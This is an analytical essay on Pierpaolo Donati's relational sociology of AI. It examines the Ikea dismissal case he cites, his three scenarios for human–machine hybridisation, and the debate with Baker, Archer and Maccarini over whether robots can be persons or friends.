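Donati calls an organisation hybridised if it gives advanced digital technology any degree of autonomy to decide and act. A law firm with a spam filter meets the minimum, since the filter automatically selects which messages the lawyers see. Which decisions an organisation hands over matters more, and Donati's main example concerns a very serious one.

In the 2021 chapter, Donati writes that on 21 November 2017 Ikea's "algorithm" fired Marica Ricutti, who worked at a store near Milan. She was a separated mother of two young children, one of them disabled. The algorithm had assigned her a 7 a.m. start, but she came at 9, as on her old shift, because she had to take her son to therapy. A manager had promised to consider her situation, "but the algorithm worked on its own and fired her". Ikea then dismissed other workers who did not follow the algorithm's instructions.

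*La Stampa*, quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, licenziati una madre con figlio disabile e padre per 5 minuti*, reported that an algorithm set the shifts of Ikea's 6,500 Italian employees every September and March, based on the flow of customers, the number of workers and the needs of each department. But setting shifts is not the same as dismissing people. The Local's *Ikea faces backlash in Italy after laying off single mother* (2017) reports that Ricutti received a warning for not keeping to the timetable on two occasions, and then a letter of dismissal. Her union representative, Marco Beretta, blamed the managers, saying that the company wanted everyone to know "they're the ones who decide".

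Beretta also attributed less to the algorithm. In the BBC's *Ikea in Italy row over sacked Milan single mum*, he says such innovations had made it harder to accommodate workers' circumstances. Ikea replied that Ricutti had agreed changes with colleagues for about half her working days but had altered other shifts without permission. It also said she had worked fewer than seven days a month over the previous eight months.

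A Milan judge sided with Ikea in 2018. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, giudice respinge ricorso mamma licenziata*, the judge found that when the shifts changed in June 2017, the company had accepted 15 of the 17 requests that Ricutti called essential and had asked other coordinators to be flexible. The judge also found that she had chosen her own hours on two days, once without a specific family need, and had closed a till at the busiest time to take a break.

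That November the judge confirmed the dismissal, also citing a vulgar insult to a superior. But Blitz Quotidiano's *Marica Ricutti, mamma con figlio disabile, licenziata* reports that the judge ordered each side to pay its own legal costs, partly because Ricutti had kept to her old shifts on a union representative's advice and had insulted her superior while under real strain at home and at work. The union still considered the dismissal disproportionate and said it would appeal. ANSA (2018) reports that Beretta called the case gender discrimination.

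Donati's version is wrong, even if the dismissal was harsh. People heard Ricutti's requests, granted most of them, lost patience and dismissed her. The other case in the news that week doesn't support him either, because it had nothing to do with an algorithm's timetable. Ikea had dismissed a father of two in Bari after 11 years, according to his union, for taking five minutes too long over a break.

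Donati ends by calling the algorithm's personality "a convenient managerial fiction", which is a much better account than his story of a machine that fires people. He proposes that managers handle the difficult cases that an algorithm cannot, which, according to the judge, Ikea's managers had been doing for months.

### Who sets the rules

The unions' complaints suggest a different lesson from the case. Two months before the dismissal, Uiltucs (2017), a retail workers' union, protested in a leaflet that Ikea kept changing hours, shifts and tasks without giving the union the say it was promised in the company agreement. The same month, Susanna Camusso, then head of the CGIL union federation, told a forum on industry that unions must bargain over the algorithm too. VareseNews' *Camusso su Fabbrica 4.0* (2017) reports her saying that an algorithm does not produce itself, because it depends on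 what the company puts into it. Another union, USB, demanded that Ikea consult workers' representatives on shifts and not rely on "the algorithm" alone.

Al-Amoudi and Lazega explain why such bargaining limits how impersonal an organisation can become. They draw on the French sociologist Jean-Daniel Reynaud, who held that an organisation's members continually negotiate the rules they work under. A program can apply a rule about early shifts to thousands of people, but somebody still has to persuade others that the rule is fair, or that a mother with a disabled son should be exempt. This persuasion never becomes routine, so personal relations survive even in very bureaucratic organisations.

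Their survival doesn't make the bargaining equal. Al-Amoudi and Lazega expect digital technology to weaken most people's ability to defend their interests when others make the rules. Ricutti's colleagues at the store walked out for two hours to support her, but the judge refused to give her the job back.

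## Three scenarios, and the dispute over relations with machines

Donati thinks societies have some choice about where hybridisation leads, because it can produce relational goods as well as relational evils. He describes three courses they could take, illustrated here with an invented care home that has a new talking robot.

In the adaptive scenario, people take up technologies as opportunities arise and repair the damage afterwards. For example, a care home buys a robot because it is short of staff, finds that the robot repeats residents' secrets to visitors, and asks the maker to limit its memory. Donati calls this harm reduction. In the turbulent scenario, people welcome every mixture of human and machine as progress, with no prior moral norm to limit them. If a resident wants the robot to keep talking to her family in her voice after she dies, nobody has grounds to object. In the relationally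 steered scenario, the home keeps the robot only if it helps people to produce relational goods, for example by giving residents more to talk about at lunch. Makers and users design it together and take care that it doesn't replace human company. Donati considers this scenario much harder to achieve than harm reduction, but it is the one he expects to lead to a good life.

The adaptive and steered scenarios overlap more than Donati suggests. Losing touch with a daughter is a harm, so a manager who counted such harms would do much of what Donati wants. Steering would also need trial and error, because nobody can know in advance how a robot will affect conversation at lunch.

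### Floridi and the missing goals

Donati links the adaptive scenario to Luciano Floridi and the "infosphere", the environment that networked devices create, and describes this environment as having no goals set in advance. Floridi would probably accept some of what Donati attributes to him. In Donati's reading, *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), which Floridi edited, moves human beings away from the centre. Donati also draws on the book for its point that digital devices are social forces as well as tools.

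But Floridi would have good reason to reject the claim about goals. In 2017 he, Corinne Cath and others published a paper on reports about AI from the White House, the European Parliament and the House of Commons. They complained that none of the reports described the future society that people would like to see. They also set goals of their own when they wrote of using policy to steer AI towards the public good, and proposed human dignity as the guide to what a good AI society would look like.

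Donati discusses this paper and objects that "public good" and "human dignity" remain abstract unless people recognise a reality beyond facts and laws. So he disagrees with Floridi about the basis for these goals, and it is misleading to present Floridi as having no such goals.

### Observation, diagnosis and guidance

Relational steering has three steps. The first, observation, is to define the problem an AI should solve as a problem in a particular set of relations. The second, diagnosis, is to establish whether how the AI works produces relational goods or evils in those relations. The third, guidance, is to change the AI so that people can master the situation and produce the goods themselves.

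Donati's example is a self-driving car. The car must detect the people and objects around it and assess their relations to the person in the driver's seat, so that this person can step in when something unexpected happens. Observation means calculating these relations and how they may develop over the next moments. Diagnosis means detecting a possible collision, and guidance means regulating the relations to make the drive safer.

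This is a poor example, because any self-driving car has to do these things. The relations in it are distances and speeds, and a fallen branch counts in much the same way as a pedestrian. The aim of avoiding harm belongs to the adaptive scenario.

A better example would start from a relation between people. Suppose a widower's neighbour drives him to the market every Thursday. A self-driving car might get him there more safely, but the two men might stop talking. Observation would begin with the Thursday drive. A few months later, diagnosis would establish whether the men still saw each other, and guidance might lead the car company to offer them shared trips. Somebody would still have to decide what to do if the neighbour was relieved to stop driving. Donati wants all the parties to steer together without a hierarchy, "as in an orchestra or a sports team", although most orchestras and teams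 are led by a conductor or coach.

Donati extends the proposal to companies, whose AI would regulate relations between producers, distributors and customers, but admits that he does "not know practical examples already in place". But a footnote to the third scenario cites the journal *Relational Social Work* for examples, so the approach may have been applied more in social work than in technology.

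The closest the chapter comes to a diagnosis is Laaser and Bolton's 2017 study of British bank branches, which found that electronic performance monitoring made colleagues care less for one another and led to more conflict. A bank could give Donati a first case of guidance by changing the monitoring in half its branches and comparing staff relations after a year.

### Lists of principles, and Teubner's separate spheres

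Donati has little faith in the usual alternatives to steering, such as lists of principles for AI and robotics. He reviews lists from an EU expert group, the House of Lords and a study for the European Parliament, and concludes that they risk being wishful thinking. In his view, the principles are hard to implement without a clear account of what a human being is, and they neglect people's relations.

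Relational steering is at least as vague as the lists of principles. Donati is right that a manager can't use a word like "fairness" to decide which worker should get the early shift. But the European Parliament's list includes a principle about relations, which is to prevent the use of technology to promote the loss of social ties. The House of Lords wants no AI to have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy, or deceive" people. Two people with opposite views of human nature might never agree on whether a robot improves lunch, but they could agree that a given weapon breaks the Lords' rule.

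The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner considers organisations with incompatible norms. In a private hospital, for example, doctors should treat the sickest patients first, while accountants should collect what patients owe. As Donati presents it, Teubner's plan is for each norm to hold in its own sphere, under general rules that keep the whole together. Donati objects that this ignores what happens between the spheres and sets no limit to hybridisation. The objection has some force. If a nurse has to enter a card number before a program will open a patient's record, she is in both spheres at once, and having separate norms for each sphere doesn't help her.

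However, Donati goes too far when he says that Teubner "simply avoids the relational issue". In a footnote, Donati quotes Teubner on the "imperialist tendencies" of political power, so Teubner presumably expects spheres to interfere with one another. Donati also needs something like Teubner's plan. People disagree about which relations are good, as Donati and Saraceno do about families, and a society that used relational goods to guide its technology would need rules for living with such disagreements.

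### Why Donati thinks a robot can't be a friend

Relational steering assumes that relations with machines differ in kind from relations between people. If a resident of the care home and her robot could be friends, their friendship would itself be a relational good, and the home would have to count it in the robot's favour.

Donati denies that a robot can be a relational subject, someone able to form a "we" with others and reflect on that relation. His main reason is that a robot's mind and body differ in nature from a human's. In his chapter for Carrigan and Porpora's volume, he describes the mind as the product of a brain, the stimuli that reach it, and the relations between the two, which contribute something of their own. He thinks these relations are so different in a machine that human and artificial minds are "two incommensurable orders of reality".

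Donati also argues that a child who calls a robot his best friend is describing a series of exchanges that are useful and satisfying to him. Communication gets its meaning from the relation in which it occurs. "Did you sleep well?" means one thing from a husband and another from a hotel receptionist, so a robot doesn't become a friend by using a friend's words. This is a good argument against treating pleasant conversation as proof of friendship, but it leaves open what relation the child and the robot have.

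Donati's confidence also varies. In 2019 he wrote that sharing something essential with another while keeping one's differences "cannot ever happen for a machine". In 2021 he called friendship with robots "unlikely", relying on Tistelgren, who argues that friends must enter the friendship of their own will and know themselves as persons, and that today's robots can't do this and may never be able to. The 2019 claim is stronger, and it needs more support than a list of abilities that machines now lack.

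### Baker's first-person perspective

Lynne Rudder Baker holds that a person must have a first-person perspective, which in its full form is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, without needing a name or description. If Baker had lost her memory and read about a philosopher called "LB", she could have wondered how LB would die without wondering how she herself would die. Baker compares a person and her body to a statue and its marble, which form a unity without being identical.

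Donati calls this view "a-relational". Baker's *Human Persons as Social Entities* in effect answers him. She argues that thinking of oneself as oneself requires a concept of oneself, and that concepts require a language, which nobody could invent alone. If a Robinson Crusoe who had never learned to speak called sharks "shark" and then used the word for a dolphin, nothing would settle whether he had made a mistake or had meant both animals all along. Only a community can provide a standard of correctness, so without communities there would be no human persons. Her account therefore does not leave society out, but Donati could still reply that relations go on shaping a person throughout life, as well as making self-awareness possible.

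He also claims that Baker's view leads to robots being "electronic persons" with rights and duties. But her view only sets a condition a robot would have to meet, and she doubted that machines could meet it. *Machine Intentions* summarises a paper she published in 1981 as arguing that machines can't act because action requires intentions, intentions require a first-person perspective, and no amount of third-person information amounts to such a perspective.

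### Archer's research assistant

Archer, Donati's co-author, thinks an AI could acquire such a perspective. In a 2021 chapter, she adds two conditions for being a person, which are reflexivity and having concerns (things that matter to someone). She thinks a body is also necessary, but it needn't be human. She sees little use in the concept of hybridity, because people have been enhancing themselves ever since herding animals improved their diet.

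Archer's case rests on a thought experiment. Homer, a medical researcher, gets an AI called Ali with his grant to help him study a lethal tumour. At first Ali only searches the data, and some of the results cast doubt on Homer's hypothesis. They discuss this and agree that they also need qualitative data, which Ali lacks the software to analyse. Ali then reads reviews of the available programs and takes responsibility for extending the research, and so acts as part of a "we". As Homer's requests grow, Ali has to work out which of his own abilities he can add to or rewrite and which tasks are beyond him. By the end, Ali is aware of how he has changed himself. Archer believes that a child becomes an "I" before becoming part of a "we", but that an AI's "I" would grow out of the "we".

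Archer defines friendship by what it produces, such as trust that survives mistakes. The friends needn't have the same motives. Homer, for example, may be motivated by his mother's death from the tumour, which Ali can't be. Archer also doesn't think that caring requires emotion. She points out that people keep spare light bulbs without feeling anything about them, while many who wept over a photograph of a dead child on an Aegean beach did nothing for asylum seekers.

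Al-Amoudi and Lazega call the process plausible even for the AI of 2018, and AI agents now routinely do much of what Ali does, such as finding and installing software, correcting their own errors and suggesting the next experiment. But this doesn't show that anything matters to them. In Archer's story Ali "wanted to help his boss", so he has a concern before the "I" has emerged. Porpora makes the related point that even in a thought experiment, the outcome depends on the AI becoming a person.

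Archer's argument about consciousness is weaker still. She says that human self-awareness consists of an inner conversation, in which people speak to themselves and listen, and that an AI with language can do both. A program can write a draft, read it and revise it, but the dispute is about whether it is aware of doing so.

### Donati's reply

Donati finds in both Baker and Archer a "severely deficient anthropology". He accepts that nobody can rule out that robots will one day behave as if they thought in the first person, but he says they would still lack the means to respond to a relation as such and to steer it. People have puzzles to solve in living together, as with the two sisters who are both kind but barely speak. Relations with robots have puzzles too, but Donati considers them games, with nothing serious at stake.

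The disagreement goes back to Archer's theory of human beings. Donati (2024), in *What is a person?*, explains that she thinks the sense of self comes from practical dealings with the world and is "prior to, and primitive to, our sociality". He thinks relations are part of what a person is from the start. His criticism therefore fits her account of children much better than her account of Ali, whose self grows out of working with Homer. Ali is the most relational person in Archer's theory, so Donati can't dismiss him as an isolated mind.

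Archer also judges friendships by the standard Donati applies to technologies, which is the relational goods they yield. If Homer and Ali come to trust each other and do better research as a result, Donati has to explain why their trust doesn't count as a relational good.

### Maccarini's middle position

In *Post-human sociality*, the Italian sociologist Maccarini (2019) neither assumes that people can have social experiences with machines nor rules it out in principle. He is more interested in what people want from such relations than in what the machines are. People can't control their friends, can't be with all of them at once, and sometimes find them boring. Someone tired of this may prefer a partner that is always polite and can be reset. Maccarini calls this "customizing the other".

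His examples include Sanbot, a robot used in some nurseries in Padua. The teachers report that children treat it like another child, and that shy children approach it more confidently than they approach their classmates. Maccarini is cautious about these reports because children also humanise many other things when they play. The teachers also plan what the robot says and does, so the children never see it act independently. He wants research into whether people develop real solidarity with such machines or are only playing, and whether children who practise on a robot get better or worse at dealing with each other.

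Some scientists describe losing themselves in the things they study, and the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina takes this as a sign of new social bonds with objects. Maccarini replies that a relationship can be intense without being social, and gives people's relationships with music as an example.

This is a better starting point than Donati's or Archer's because it doesn't require first settling what a robot is. The worry is that the owner of a robot companion never has to put up with anything. That worry would shrink if somebody built a companion that could refuse.

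### The supervenience step

Donati has one argument that would settle the matter if it worked. He says there can be no relational good between humans and robots for the "simple fact" that their relation supervenes on something different. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, if no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. In symbols, for any x and y:

If B(x) = B(y), then A(x) = A(y).

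Let A be the qualities of a relation and B the nature of those in it and of their dealings with each other. Supervenience then means that if two pairs are exactly alike in B, their relations have the same qualities. Donati needs a different principle:

If B(x) ≠ B(y), then A(x) ≠ A(y).

This doesn't follow. Two clocks that show different times must differ internally, but a wind-up clock and a quartz clock can still show the same time. Donati adds in a footnote that the human–robot relationship would be equivalent to a human one if the robot were human. That is true, but it doesn't show that a robot must be human for the relationships to be equivalent.

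Donati's principle would also imply that no two pairs of people could both have a friendship, since, as he points out himself, no two brains are identical. He would presumably answer that only some differences matter. He would then have to explain why the difference between a human being and a machine is one of them, and supervenience can't provide the reason.

Donati's account of the mind also doesn't show why a machine couldn't be a friend. An artificial network has connections that respond to stimuli and change with them, and he doesn't explain what the connections in a human mind do that friendship requires. A more promising reason is that friendship involves giving something up. A friend who sits up all night at the hospital loses sleep and could have gone home. Archer mentions rust and power cuts as dangers to a robot, so a machine could have something to lose, but this would matter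 for friendship only if the machine minded losing it.

Consciousness is therefore the strongest ground for Donati's conclusion. If the robot feels nothing, it can't return the resident's care, so the two can't produce a good together. But Donati has set aside whether machines can think, and he can't do that if his conclusion depends on whether they feel.

### What more capable machines could test

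Some of Donati's claims concern what machines can do, such as his claim that no AI can manage the puzzles of human relations as people do. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning quarrelling siblings to a human mediator, an AI mediator or no help, and checking a year later which pairs were on good terms. If the AI did as well as the human mediators, he would be wrong. Donati also claims that algorithms will always need managers for the difficult cases. A company could test this by having managers and an AI decide the same requests for shift changes, and asking the staff which decisions were fairer. Even if the staff chose the AI's decisions, the company would have a reason to keep the managers, since workers need a person who answers for the decision.

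The claim about steering is also testable, if steering means noticing that a relation is going wrong and doing something about it. An AI in Ali's position might notice that Homer had stopped trusting its results and, without instructions, set its task aside to find out why. This would count against the practical version of Donati's claim, though it wouldn't show that the AI cared about Homer.

Nothing a machine does could refute Donati's claim that machines are different in nature, because he says they might behave like first-person thinkers and still lack what matters. Archer has the reverse difficulty, since nothing Ali does proves that he has an inner life. Users' reactions can't settle the question either. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) describes how people attribute intentions, emotions and even moral responsibility to AI, but people also treat simple machines such as printers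 as if they had minds.

Marchetti (2026) suggests judging robots by their consequences for our lives instead of by their metaphysical status. Donati could do the same and keep most of relational steering. The care home would judge the robot only by its effect on relations among people, and wouldn't need to prove that nobody can be friends with it. It would have to reconsider if the robot turned out to have concerns of its own.
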